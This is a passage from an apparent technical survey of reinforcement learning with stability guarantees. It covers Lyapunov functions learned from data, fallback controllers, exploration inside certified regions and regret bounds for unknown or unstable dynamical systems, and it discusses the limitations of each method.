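Wigmore and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold as the network improves. After each batch of data, they compute $R$, the share of steps in which the known policy acted. If $R$ is above a set minimum, they raise the threshold by an amount proportional to $1-R$. If the network never learns to keep the queues short, $R$ may stay above that minimum and the threshold can rise without limit. The stability proof covers any fixed threshold but not a rising one. Setting a maximum threshold in advance would restore the guarantee for the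 whole run, because the known policy would then always take over above that level.

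## Certificates learned from data

For a queue, the backlog or its square often works as a Lyapunov function, and an operator can write it down before learning begins. Lyapunov functions are harder to find for robots and drones. Mechanical energy is a common guess, but it fails when the controller has to add energy to reach the goal, as when a motor too weak to lift a hanging pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth to get it upright. If nobody can supply a formula, the learner has to build a Lyapunov function from data.

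The most direct method represents $V$ by a neural network. The learner collects states $x_i$ together with the states $x_i'$ that followed them under its policy, then adjusts the network to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,\;V(x_i')-(1-\alpha)V(x_i)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction by which $V$ should fall at each step. The network's design has to force $V$ to be positive away from the target, since otherwise the constant function 0 would fit perfectly. Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, also use the learned function to train the policy, by penalising actions that fail to lower $V$ by a set amount.

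### Value functions and discounting

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a function that resembles a Lyapunov function. The value function $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the total future cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $x$, and the network that estimates it is known as a critic. In a deterministic system without discounting, the future cost from $x$ is the cost of the current step plus the future cost from the next state, so

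$$V^{\pi}(x')-V^{\pi}(x)=-c(x).$$

The value function therefore falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses value functions as the candidate functions in its experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) allows the candidate to be the cost of the current state alone. Policy updates that reduce this cost are then the same, up to a scale factor, as those of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that simply minimises total cost.

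Most algorithms, however, discount future costs by a factor $\gamma<1$, and this changes the identity to

$$V^{\pi}(x')-V^{\pi}(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)V^{\pi}(x)-c(x)}{\gamma}.$$

With discounting, the value function falls from one step to the next only if the current cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V^{\pi}(x)$. Suppose a policy passes through state A at a cost of 1 and state B at a cost of 10, then reaches the goal, where the cost is zero. Without discounting, the values of A and B are 11 and 10. With $\gamma=0.8$ they are 9 and 10, so the value rises from A to B even though the policy is heading straight for the goal.

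Heavier discounting can make the optimal policy unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ with cost $x^2+u^2$. The optimal policy stabilises this system exactly when the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than $1/3$. At $\gamma=0.3$ the policy lets the state grow by about 8 percent per step, because a stronger correction would increase the immediate cost by more than it would reduce the discounted future cost.

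Long and colleagues build on an older method that adds a quadratic correction to the value function and tests a set of matrix inequalities. In this example, the older method certifies stability only for $\gamma>0.809$. The gap between 0.333 and 0.809 is due to the test, because in one dimension the value function is a multiple of $x^2$, which falls whenever the policy is stable.

Long and colleagues narrow the gap by no longer requiring $V$ to fall at every step. Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be the next $M$ states after $x$. They require

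$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i)<V(x),\qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\ge 1,$$

with nonnegative weights $\sigma_i$. If $V$ were at least $V(x)$ at all $M$ later states, the weighted average would be too, so $V$ must be lower at one of them. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of states, never more than $M$ steps apart, along which $V$ keeps falling. The policy that passes through A and B satisfies the condition with $M=2$ and equal weights, since the average of 10 and 0 is below 9. In the matrix test, looking two steps ahead lowers the certified threshold for $\gamma$ from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

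On a single run, this relaxation allows the state to leave the certified region for up to $M-1$ steps before it returns, which is dangerous if there is a drop just outside. As with other multi-step drift conditions, the learner also has to keep its policy fixed during those steps.

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues add a neural network to the critic as a correction and train a second network to choose the weights. They tested pendulum policies with $M=15$ and policies for swinging up a pole hinged to a cart with $M=20$. Outside a small ball around the target, the condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 sampled for the cart and pole. They trained the policies and certificates in simulators. The certificate requires trajectories that start from randomly chosen states, which a learner on a single run can't get.

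Ten thousand tests without a failure suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that the condition fails on less than 0.03 percent of the state space. But a region that small could still contain a resting point far from the target, and a run that enters the region might never leave.

### From sampled states to every state

To prove that $V$ decreases at states between the samples, a checker needs a bound on how fast the one-step change in $V$ varies with the state. Take the system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ with the policy $u=-1.5x$, so that each state is half the previous one, and let $V(x)=|x|$. The one-step change is then $\Delta(x)=-0.5|x|$. Suppose the checker can evaluate $\Delta$ only on the grid $-1,-0.9,\dots,1$. Every state in between is within $\tau=0.05$ of a grid point.

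A Lipschitz constant $L$ for $\Delta$ is a number such that $|\Delta(x)-\Delta(y)|\le L|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. If $y$ is a state whose nearest grid point is $x$, then

$$\Delta(y)\le\Delta(x)+L\tau,$$

so $V$ falls at $y$ provided that it falls by more than $L\tau$ at $x$. Here $V$ has slope at most 1 and the next state changes half as fast as the current one, which gives $L=0.5+1=1.5$ and a margin of $0.075$. At the grid point 0.2, $V$ falls by 0.1 and passes. At 0.1 it falls by only 0.05 and fails. The check therefore proves a decrease for every state between 0.15 and 1 in absolute value. A grid ten times finer extends the proof down to 0.015, but no grid reaches the target itself, where $V$ is already zero.

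Berkenkamp and colleagues use a more general constant,

$$L=L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V,$$

where $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. In the example it equals $1\times2\times2.5+1=6$, because the formula adds the effect of the policy to the natural growth of the state when in fact they pull in opposite directions. The margin rises to 0.3, and the same grid then certifies only states beyond 0.65.

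The margin matters most for neural networks. A learned policy could have a narrow bump between 0.5 and 0.6 that pushes the state outwards without affecting any grid point. If the network's Lipschitz constant allows such a bump and $L$ is 20, the margin is 1, which is twice the largest decrease on this grid, so no grid point passes until the checker refines the grid or restricts the network.

Interval methods divide the space into boxes and compute an upper bound on the change in $V$ over each box, instead of using a single constant for the whole space. If the bound is positive, they split the box and try again. Long and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that works with such bounds, to prove their multi-step condition for small controllers that they trained together with $V$. On a pendulum, looking three steps ahead instead of one increased the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 in their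 units of volume. On a drone moving in a vertical plane, the gain was 10 percent. Unlike the results for the larger policies, these are proofs, but they require known equations of motion and networks with layers of 8 or 16 units.

Both approaches need much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. The grid above has 21 points. A grid with the same spacing has 86 million points in the six dimensions of the planar drone and about 7 million billion in the twelve dimensions of a drone that flies freely.

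If the learner has estimated the dynamics, it also needs a bound on its prediction error. Suppose it may mispredict the next state by up to 0.1. Since $V$ has slope 1, the required decrease rises by 0.1. States within 0.2 of the target then can't pass, however fine the grid, because $V$ falls there by less than 0.1. Only more data can reduce this part of the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues take the error bound from a statistical model that is more certain near its data. They require the bounds to hold together for every state, action and model update with probability at least $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ limits the chance that any of their certificates is ever wrong.

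Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, find that the field has moved since 2017 from model-based to model-free methods. For Lyapunov methods, they say the main open problem is whether a certificate stays valid when networks only approximate the true functions and when the system visits states unlike the training data. The move to model-free methods probably makes this problem harder, because a learner without a model has no predictions whose error can be bounded.

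### A decrease in a fitted model

A learner can also use a model without bounding its error. *LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) first runs a standard hand-designed controller with added noise and records the results. It then adds nonlinear features to the state to form a longer vector $z$ and fits a linear model $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t$. For a linear model with quadratic costs, a known equation gives the optimal value function, which is used as $V$. The algorithm SAC then trains a policy in simulated episodes, with a penalty whenever the model predicts that an action will raise $V$. The penalty concentrates on the worst quarter of each batch.

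Kushwaha and Biron prove that if $V$ falls by a fixed fraction at every step, the state of the fitted model converges geometrically to the target. They acknowledge that extending the proof to the real system would require analyzing the model's error. Their experiments also set the fraction to zero, which only requires that $V$ not increase. They claim that this still implies convergence, but a state that never moves from a point away from the target also satisfies the condition.

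Kushwaha and Biron further weakened the link to the real system by dividing $A$ by 1.31 before computing $V$. Without control, the state in their fitted model of a cart balancing a pole grew by up to 31 percent per step. In one dimension, the fitted model would be $z_{t+1}=1.31z_t+u_t$ and the rescaled model would be $z_{t+1}=z_t+u_t$. The action $u=-0.2z$ shrinks the state to $0.8z$ in the rescaled model and draws no penalty, but in the fitted model the state grows to $1.11z$.

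The measured benefits are mixed. On the balancing task, SAC reached an average reward of 106 with a standard deviation of 52 over five training runs. A variant that penalised the average violation instead of the worst quarter reached 132 with a standard deviation of 1. On the four drone tasks, both variants scored 4 to 15 percent below SAC. When Kushwaha and Biron instead added the change in $V$ to the reward, much as STOP does for queues, the learner scored over 90 percent below SAC on the two tasks with a freely flying drone. These figures are for the best evaluation in each training run, so they don't measure how far the system strayed while learning.

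### A critic with a fallback policy

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, obtain a guarantee that holds even if the critic is wrong. They assume a fallback policy that brings the system to the target from every state. At each step, the algorithm tries to refit the critic so that its value for the current state and action is at least $\bar\nu$ below the last accepted value and lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to the target. If such a fit exists, the algorithm uses the critic to choose the next action; otherwise it uses the fallback policy.

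The proof bounds the number of successful critic fits. Each one lowers the accepted value by at least $\bar\nu$, and the value cannot go below zero. If the value starts at 100 and $\bar\nu$ is 0.5, fewer than 200 fits can succeed. After the last success, the fallback policy acts forever, and by assumption it reaches the target from whatever state the system is in.

The argument does not use the critic's accuracy, so it would work equally well for a critic that had learned nothing. The decreasing value is a budget that limits how often the learner may act. In the excursion template for queues, this corresponds to capping the number of excursions at a constant. On a single run the budget eventually runs out, and the long-run average cost becomes that of the fallback policy, however good the critic is by then.

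In the experiments, a reset restored the budget at the start of each episode. Osinenko and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a target within 30 seconds, starting from the same position each time, with a patch of slow ground nearby. Across 25 training runs, CALF reached the target in every episode and learned to drive around the patch, which the fallback policy did not account for. A similar learner with no fallback policy reached the target in only some of its training runs. The guarantee covers reaching the target but not the lower cost, which was measured in the experiments.

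In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to random systems and report reproducing their best results on a real robot. If the fallback policy reaches the target with probability at least $1-\eta$ from every state, so does the combination. Any trap breaks this condition, because the probability of reaching the target from inside it is zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to a robot whose fallback policy has a 5 percent chance of causing a fall down the stairs from which it cannot recover.

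The latest version no longer learns during the run. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) take a fixed policy and critic from earlier training and switch between that policy and the fallback policy. They state that their method does not prevent constraint violations on the way to the target.

### Data from policies that nobody has certified

A learner without such a fallback policy needs data to certify a policy, but on a single run it has to act under some policy to collect that data before it has certified one. To learn whether a new policy brings the system back from a steep tilt, the learner may have to tilt the system and try it. If the policy fails, the test has caused the harm. Data from a good policy don't solve this, because a good policy keeps the system close to the target, so the data contain little information about states further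 out.

The usual approach is to start with a small certified region and grow it outwards. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a given Lyapunov function $V$ and an initial policy that stabilises the system near the target. They look for the largest $c$ such that some policy provably lowers $V$ at every state with $V(x)\le c$. These states form a region of attraction, meaning that every run that starts inside it stays inside and converges to the target. The learner then tries only actions that keep the system in this region, even under the worst prediction its model allows. The new data shrink the prediction errors near the edge, so the next policy can be certified on a larger region.

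The system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ shows how this works. Suppose the motor can push with at most 3 units, the policy is still $u=-1.5x$ up to that limit, and the grid is fine enough to ignore its margin. The learner has data for $|x|\le1$, where its predictions are accurate to 0.1. It also knows that the error grows by at most 0.9 for each unit of distance from the data. To certify a state beyond 1, it needs

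$$0.5|x|>0.1+0.9(|x|-1),$$

which holds up to $|x|=2$. Runs from anywhere in this region come to within 0.2 of the target and stay there, since the next state from inside that band is at most $0.1+0.1$.

The learner can now explore states up to 2 without a reset. From $x=1$, for example, a push of −0.2 takes it to somewhere between 1.7 and 1.9, and the certified policy can bring it back. Beyond 2 the motor is at its limit and $V$ falls by only $3-|x|$ per step, so the region grows more slowly. Data from states up to 2 extend the region to 2.47, the next round extends it to 2.70, and later rounds approach 2.9. No policy can bring back a state beyond 3, because doubling the state adds more than the motor can subtract.

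The result depends heavily on the bound of 0.9. If the error could grow by 1.5 per unit of distance, a step from near the edge at 2 could land at 2.6, outside the certified region. Data from inside the region can't rule this out, because the dynamics could change more sharply just beyond it. The bound has to come from prior knowledge, such as the physics of the machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is generally impossible without such assumptions.

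"Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees" reports that its algorithm improved a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, with noise only in the measurements, so the certificate does not cover a gust of wind that pushes the pendulum out of the certified region. The learner must also be able to steer the system to the states it needs to measure, and a certificate that the system will return to its target does not ensure this.

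## Continuous systems with and without a known stabilising controller

Berkenkamp and colleagues' learner starts with a policy that already stabilises the system near its target. Without such a policy, the cost a learner accumulates while searching for one depends on how fast the state grows. A neglected queue that gains 0.15 jobs per step grows linearly, while a system that multiplies its state by 1.5 at each step grows exponentially. In much of control theory, the cost of a step is the square of the state, which grows even faster.

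| Steps without control | Queue that starts with 1 job | State that starts at 1 | Squared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 58 | 3,325 |
| 20 | 4 | 3,325 | 11 million |

For queues, the cost of an excursion grew roughly with the square of its length. Here, each extra step multiplies the cost by 2.25, so doubling the time a learner needs to identify the system squares the cost.

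### Systems that cannot blow up

*NEORL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm, NeoRL, for nonlinear systems of the form $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+w_t$, where $f$ is unknown and $w_t$ is random noise. NeoRL models $f$ with a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state with an uncertainty that shrinks near the data, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' model. NeoRL treats any function as a plausible candidate for $f$ if the function's values differ from the predictions by no more than a stated multiple of the uncertainty.

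NeoRL plans optimistically, picking the pair with the lowest average cost $A(\pi,f)$ among all policies $\pi$ and all plausible functions $f$. It runs the policy for a number of steps, updates the model, doubles the number of steps and repeats, without a reset. If the real system behaves as well as the plausible one, the policy is as good as the optimal one. Otherwise, the learner collects data where its model was wrong.

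Optimism can send the system into states the learner knows little about, which would be reckless on an unstable machine. Sukhija and colleagues therefore assume that every policy $\pi$ the learner might try has a Lyapunov function $V^{\pi}$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V^{\pi}(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le\gamma V^{\pi}(x)+K,\qquad C_l\,\xi(\|x\|)\le V^{\pi}(x)\le C_u\,\xi(\|x\|),$$

where $\xi$ is an increasing function and $\gamma<1$. The first part is a form of geometric drift. The second part deals with switching between policies that have separate Lyapunov functions. At a switch, the value can rise by a factor of at most $C_u/C_l$, and the learner can undo the rise by keeping each policy for more than

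$$\frac{\log(C_u/C_l)}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

steps. For the functions $x+3y$ and $3x+y$ from the earlier two-queue example, the factor is 3. If each function fell by 10 percent per step under its own policy, eleven steps would be enough.

With high probability, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $\Gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, where $\Gamma_T$ measures how much can be learned about $f$ from $T$ observations. For a common choice of Gaussian process, $\Gamma_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d_x+d_u+1}$, for $d_x$ state dimensions and $d_u$ action dimensions. The average cost therefore converges to the optimum, but the bound can take a long time to become informative. With two state dimensions, one action dimension and every constant set to 1, it drops below $T$ only after about 200 billion steps. A simplified version of NeoRL did much better than this in experiments, approaching the optimal average cost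 without resets on seven simulated systems, including a soft robotic arm with a 58-dimensional state.

Sukhija and colleagues consider the energy assumption mild because real motors have limited force. They prove that if all actions are bounded and one policy satisfies the drift condition, then the same $V$ works for every policy, with a larger $K$. This is because any two bounded actions lead to next states a bounded distance apart, so the values of $V$ there differ by a bounded amount.

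But this argument also shows how strong the assumption is. If doing nothing is one of the policies, then it satisfies the drift condition too, so the system has to settle down without any control. If a system multiplies its state by 1.5 at each step and its motor can push by at most 1 unit, the motor can't bring the state back once it exceeds 2, so no policy satisfies the condition. The Gaussian process assumption also rules out exponential growth. It implies that $f$ is bounded or, in an alternative version, that the state changes by a bounded amount per step and so grows at most linearly.

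Croissant, Abeille and Bouchard (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in near-continuous time for continuous state-action spaces*, study systems such as those in advertising and finance, where interactions are frequent and each has only a small effect. Interactions happen at random times, on average $\varepsilon$ apart, and in each one the state moves by $\varepsilon\mu(x,a)$ plus noise. The stability condition requires a single Lyapunov function $\mathcal{V}$ with

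$$\mathcal{V}\bigl(x+\varepsilon\mu(x,a)-x'-\varepsilon\mu(x',a)\bigr)\le(1-\varepsilon c)\,\mathcal{V}(x-x')$$

for all states $x$ and $x'$, every action $a$ and every candidate $\mu$. Two copies of the system that take the same action must therefore move closer together. In the system that multiplies its state by 1.5, the shared action cancels out and the gap between the copies grows by half at each step, so the condition fails.

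The learner estimates $\mu$ by least squares and plans optimistically among the values that fit the data. It determines which values fit using concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that noise causes an estimation error above a given size. As in Adler and Subramanian's proof for queues, these bounds are usable because the Lyapunov condition keeps the state in a limited region with high probability.

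The regret is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T+\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms and an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent of $\varepsilon$. The first term comes from planning. Croissant and colleagues approximate the many small jumps by a continuous random motion, for which a differential equation gives the optimal policy, and this approximation adds regret at a constant rate. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the rate is about 0.01 per unit of time, and the first term exceeds the second, which comes from learning, after 10,000 units.

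### Identifying an unstable linear system

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, drop the assumption that the system is stable under every policy. Their system is linear,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

and the learner knows neither of the matrices $A$ and $B$ nor any stabilising controller. An adversary may choose the disturbances $w_t$, up to size 1, and a new convex cost function at each step, which the learner sees only after acting. The learner does know that, without disturbances, some sequence of $k$ actions can bring the state to zero. It also knows a bound $\beta$ on the norms of $A$ and $B$, and a number $\kappa$ that describes how hard the system is to steer.

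The algorithm has three phases. In the first, the learner identifies the system by applying control inputs so large that they dominate the disturbances. Averaging many measurements wouldn't work, because an adversary can choose disturbances that all bias the estimates in the same direction.

For example, suppose the system is $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t+w_t$ and the state is 1. The learner applies an action of 1,000, then an action of 0. The next two states are about 1,001.5 and 1,502. Dividing the first by 1,000 gives about 1 as the coefficient of $u_t$. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.5 as the coefficient of $x_t$, with an error of at most about 0.001, because a disturbance of size 1 is small compared with 1,001.5. The total squared cost of these two states is over 3 million.

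With several inputs, the learner pushes along one input at a time and waits $k$ steps before the next push. The effect of earlier pushes may grow during the wait, and each new push has to dominate it, so the pushes get exponentially larger. The phase lasts only $d_u(k+1)+1$ steps for $d_u$ inputs.

In the second phase, the learner computes a controller that stabilises the estimated system. The estimates are accurate enough for the same controller to stabilise the real one, and the learner runs it until the state is small again. In the third phase, it switches to an existing online control algorithm that needs a stabilising controller to start from. The total regret is at most

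$$2^{O(\mathcal{L}\log\mathcal{L})}+\tilde{O}\bigl(\mathrm{poly}(\mathcal{L},\kappa^*)\,T^{2/3}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum of the dimensions and other system parameters, and $\kappa^*$ describes how hard the stabilised system is to steer. The reference is the best policy in a class of linear controllers that respond to past disturbances. If the costs are strongly convex, as squared costs are, the power $2/3$ improves to $1/2$.

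The exponential term is added to the regret only once. An earlier algorithm for random disturbances and quadratic costs, which Chen and Hazan cite, had regret of order $2^{\mathcal{L}}\sqrt{T}$, so the exponential factor multiplied the term that grows with the length of the run. With $\mathcal{L}=20$ and a run of 100 million steps, $2^{\mathcal{L}}\sqrt{T}$ is about 10 billion, while $2^{\mathcal{L}}+\sqrt{T}$ is about 1 million.

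For some systems, the coefficient of $T^{2/3}$ may be exponential in the dimension of the state too, because the proof bounds $\kappa^*$ by a polynomial in $\beta^k$, and $k$ can be as large as that dimension.

### The startup cost is unavoidable

Chen and Hazan also prove that every learner incurs an exponential startup cost on some system. They draw the entries of a $d\times d$ matrix $A$ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $40/d$. The state starts as a unit vector and follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+u_t$, with no disturbances. Anyone who knows $A$ can bring the state to zero in one step by choosing $u_t=-Ax_t$.

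At each step, a learner that doesn't know $A$ observes only the effect of $A$ on the current state. The proof assumes that the learner also receives extra information, namely the effect of $A$ on each of its past actions. After $t$ steps, the learner therefore knows the effect of $A$ on at most $2t$ directions.

Now split the current state into a part along the known directions and a remainder $h_t$. The learner can predict what $A$ does to the known part and cancel it. But $A$ turns $h_t$ into a fresh random vector, and the learner has to choose its action before seeing this vector. During the first $d/8$ steps, at least three quarters of all directions remain unexplored. The part of the next state along these directions has an average squared length of at least $30\|h_t\|^2$. The proof uses only a factor of 2, which holds except with exponentially small probability, and repeating the argument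 gives

$$\|x_T\|^2\ge2^{d/8-1}\qquad\text{for }T=d/8.$$

With 800 dimensions, the squared state after 100 steps is at least $2^{99}$, or about $6\times10^{29}$. Acting at random doesn't help, because a randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of which fails on most matrices. The disturbances are zero, so the loss comes entirely from not knowing $A$. If the learner had been given the stabilising controller $-A$ at the start, its total loss would have been at most a constant.

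The construction is a worst case in which about 39 in 40 of the random matrix's modes are unstable when $d$ is large. A machine with 800 dimensions may have only two unstable modes. The earlier algorithm by Zhang, Nakahira and Qu can then do much better, because it explores only the unstable directions.

Chen and Hazan's algorithm is also hard to use on real equipment, because its control inputs may be exponentially large. A motor with limited force can't carry out the first phase and may be unable to bring the state back afterwards. Chen and Hazan leave open whether a learner could achieve the same regret with smaller inputs.

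### Dropping controllers that fail a test

Engineers often have several controllers to choose from, perhaps designed for different guesses about the machine's weight. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner with $N$ candidate controllers for an unknown nonlinear system. At least one of them is stabilising, but the learner doesn't know which. It treats the controllers as black boxes and sees only the state and the cost at each step.

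The learner does know how well a good controller performs. If a good controller takes over in state $x_s$ at time $s$, then at every later time $t$

$$\|x_t\|\le c\,\rho^{\,t-s}\|x_s\|+e,$$

where $c$, $\rho<1$ and the disturbance allowance $e$ are known constants. The algorithm, Exp3-ISS, checks this inequality at every step and permanently drops a controller as soon as it fails. A good controller never fails. A bad one may pass for a while, but the state obeys the inequality as long as it does.

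Suppose $c=2$, $\rho=0.8$ and $e=1$, and a controller that takes over at state 10 lets the state grow by half at each step. The state is 15 after one step, which is within the limit of 17, and 22.5 after two, which exceeds the limit of 13.8, so the learner drops the controller. If the next candidate is equally bad, it starts at 22.5 and leaves the state at about 51. Each such controller multiplies the state by 2.25, so ten in a row multiply it by about 3,300 and the squared cost by 11 million.

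Such a streak of bad picks is unlikely when many of the candidate controllers are good, but the expected cost can still be large. If 40 of 80 candidates are bad, the chance that the first ten picks are all bad is about 1 in 1,900. In the example, this event alone adds about 5,700 times the square of the initial state to the expected cost.

Among the controllers that remain, the algorithm favours those with low observed costs, using the bandit algorithm Exp3. It keeps each controller for a minimum time unless the controller fails, so that a surviving controller has time to shrink the state before the next switch. In the example, the minimum is eight steps. The regret is at most of order

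$$N^{1/3}T^{2/3}+e^{O(M)},$$

up to logarithms, where $M$ is the number of candidates that don't satisfy the inequality in general. The reference is the best candidate that satisfies it and also has a second property, that runs from different starting states converge under it.

The exponent depends on the number of bad controllers instead of the dimension, because the learner can't infer anything about one black-box controller from another. Li and colleagues explain that the learner may have to try every bad candidate at least once. An engineer can reduce the exponent by offering fewer and better candidates. If none passes, the algorithm has to stop or start again with looser constants.

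Li and colleagues tested Exp3-ISS on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with 81 candidate controllers and 100 trials. Exp3 without the stability test caused large spikes in the drone's path. An older method that settles on the first controller to pass its test did better than Exp3-ISS at first, but its regret kept growing linearly because it didn't search for a better controller. An operator who can't keep experimenting might still prefer the older method.

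### Testing every model at once

*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) replaces the candidate controllers with $m$ candidate models of the system. Each model predicts the next state and comes with a policy designed for it. The learner keeps a running total $s_i$ of each model's squared prediction errors. Every $H$ steps it draws a model with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta s_i}$, for a constant $\eta$, and follows that model's policy. It also adds noise to its actions, with a variance that shrinks roughly like $1/t$.

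This method uses data far more efficiently. Running a black-box controller for a step gives information about that controller only, while a single observed transition tests all $m$ models at once. The learner can rule out a model without ever running its policy. The regret is at most

$$C\,\frac{d_u\,(\ln T+H\ln m)}{\Delta}+C',$$

where $\Delta$ measures how easily the learner can tell the models apart. With a thousand candidates and a million steps, $\ln T+\ln m$ is about 21, while $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 100,000. Muehlebach and colleagues describe the regret of switching control as much worse than theirs, but that method solves a harder problem.

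The improvement relies on several assumptions. The true dynamics must be among the models, or one model must be the closest to them in every state and under every action. The system must also satisfy persistent excitation, which means that whichever policy is running, the added noise makes every wrong model's average squared error at least $\Delta$ times the noise variance. If two models differ only in states that the system rarely visits, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the bound is useless. Finally, the policy designed for the true model must have a smooth cost-to-go function $V$ that satisfies a drift-like inequality.

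The proof uses this $V$ as a Lyapunov function. With the true model's policy, $V$ falls by the current cost, apart from a constant allowance and the effect of the noise. With a wrong policy, $V$ may grow by a constant factor per step. The chance of using a wrong policy at step $t$ is at most $H^2/(t-H)^2$ once $t>H$, so the expected number of steps under wrong policies is at most $3H$, however long the run. The total growth is then at most

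$$e^{3c_2H},$$

where $c_2$ bounds the growth under a wrong policy.

This factor is part of the constant $C$, so the bound still includes the exponential effect of instability. For the system $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t$ with policies no steeper than $-1.5x$, the paper's formula gives $c_2 > 160$. Even with $H=1$, the factor exceeds $10^{200}$. The true growth is much smaller, since a wrong policy in this family can at most triple the state in one step, but the bound gives no useful assurance about the first steps on an unstable machine.

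The excitation condition can also be impossible to meet at the start. Muehlebach and colleagues scale down the errors at very large states so that these states don't dominate the error totals. This scaling puts an upper limit on every error, but the condition requires the error to grow in proportion to the noise variance, and the theorem prescribes strong noise early on. For 500 models, the formulas give a required error above the limit for at least the first six blocks of $H$ steps. Muehlebach and colleagues state that the same bounds hold without the scaling, with more complicated constants.

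In simulation, the learner was close to optimal after about 25 steps on a linear system with 20 state dimensions, and the results were similar with 10 and with 10,000 models. But the true system in this test is stable without control, though some of the candidate models are not. In a second simulation, the learner had 500 models, none of them exactly right, and took less than a second longer to swing up a pendulum on a cart than a controller that knew the true dynamics. A pendulum that falls can be swung up again, so neither test shows what would happen if early mistakes were hard to reverse.

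Muehlebach and colleagues extend their results to infinite families of models. If the family is described by $p$ numerical parameters, as with a neural network, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d_uTp}$, up to logarithmic factors. The logarithmic bound therefore depends on having a finite list of distinguishable models.

### Partial observation and known dynamics

So far the learner has observed the full state, but in many systems it has only sensor readings, such as a few temperatures in a large building. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) studies a method for stabilising an unknown linear system from such readings by identifying only its unstable part. The number of samples depends on the number of unstable modes, not on the full dimension.

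The idea is to look at delayed effects. Suppose a system has one mode that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and one that shrinks by half. Ten steps after a push, the first has grown 58-fold and the second has shrunk to about a thousandth, so the readings show almost nothing but the unstable mode. The learner arranges its estimates of such delayed responses in a matrix and extracts a small model of the unstable part from it. It then designs a controller $K$ for this model $F$ and treats the stable part $G$ as a modelling error. The controller works on the whole system if

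$$\left\|K(I-FK)^{-1}\right\|\cdot\|G\|<1,$$

where the norms measure the largest amplification at any frequency.

Zhang and colleagues call this small-gain condition necessary and sufficient, and present it as a fundamental limit on stabilisation. It is necessary only if a single controller must work with every stable part up to a given size. A particular system may be stabilisable even if the condition fails, but the learner would need to know more about its stable part.

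The learner knows neither the dynamics nor a stabilising controller, but it collects data in repeated trials, each starting from state zero after a reset. The model has no disturbances apart from sensor noise. The estimates use readings from late in each trial, when the unstable modes have already grown. A reset removes this growth before the next trial. On a single run, the learner would have to bring the state back down before it had a stabilising controller, so the sample bound doesn't carry over to that setting.

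At the other extreme, *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) assumes that the learner knows $A$ and $B$ exactly and sees the whole cost function after each action. Only the future disturbances and costs are unknown. After each step, the learner can work out the disturbance from the new state and calculate where each of $N$ candidate policies would have taken the system. It follows a weighted average of these hypothetical paths, giving more weight to policies with low costs. A separate controller steers the real state back to the average whenever the weights change.

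The regret is at most the regret of choosing the weights plus the cost of these corrections. If the paths stay within a bounded distance of one another and the corrections have bounded cost, the total is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. For a thousand policies and a million steps, this is about 2,600, ignoring constants. Strongly convex costs reduce the order to $\log N$, regardless of the length of the run. The bound has no exponential startup term because the learner has nothing to identify. A destabilising candidate would violate the bounded-distance assumption, but the learner could detect this in its calculations without running the policy on the machine.

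Xu points out that the system doesn't have to be stabilisable. If no action affects some component of the state, that component is the same under every policy and never needs correction. Even if such a component grows by half at each step, the learner's regret can still be small, because the state grows without limit under the reference policy too.

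## Staying inside a safe set with a way back

A drone can have low regret and settle near its target in the long run, yet still hit a wall once on the way. If a single impact would destroy it, the learner needs a stronger guarantee. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of states that satisfy the constraints, such as all positions clear of the walls. The aim is

$$\Pr(x_t\in\mathcal{X}\ \text{for every } t\ge0)\ge1-\delta.$$

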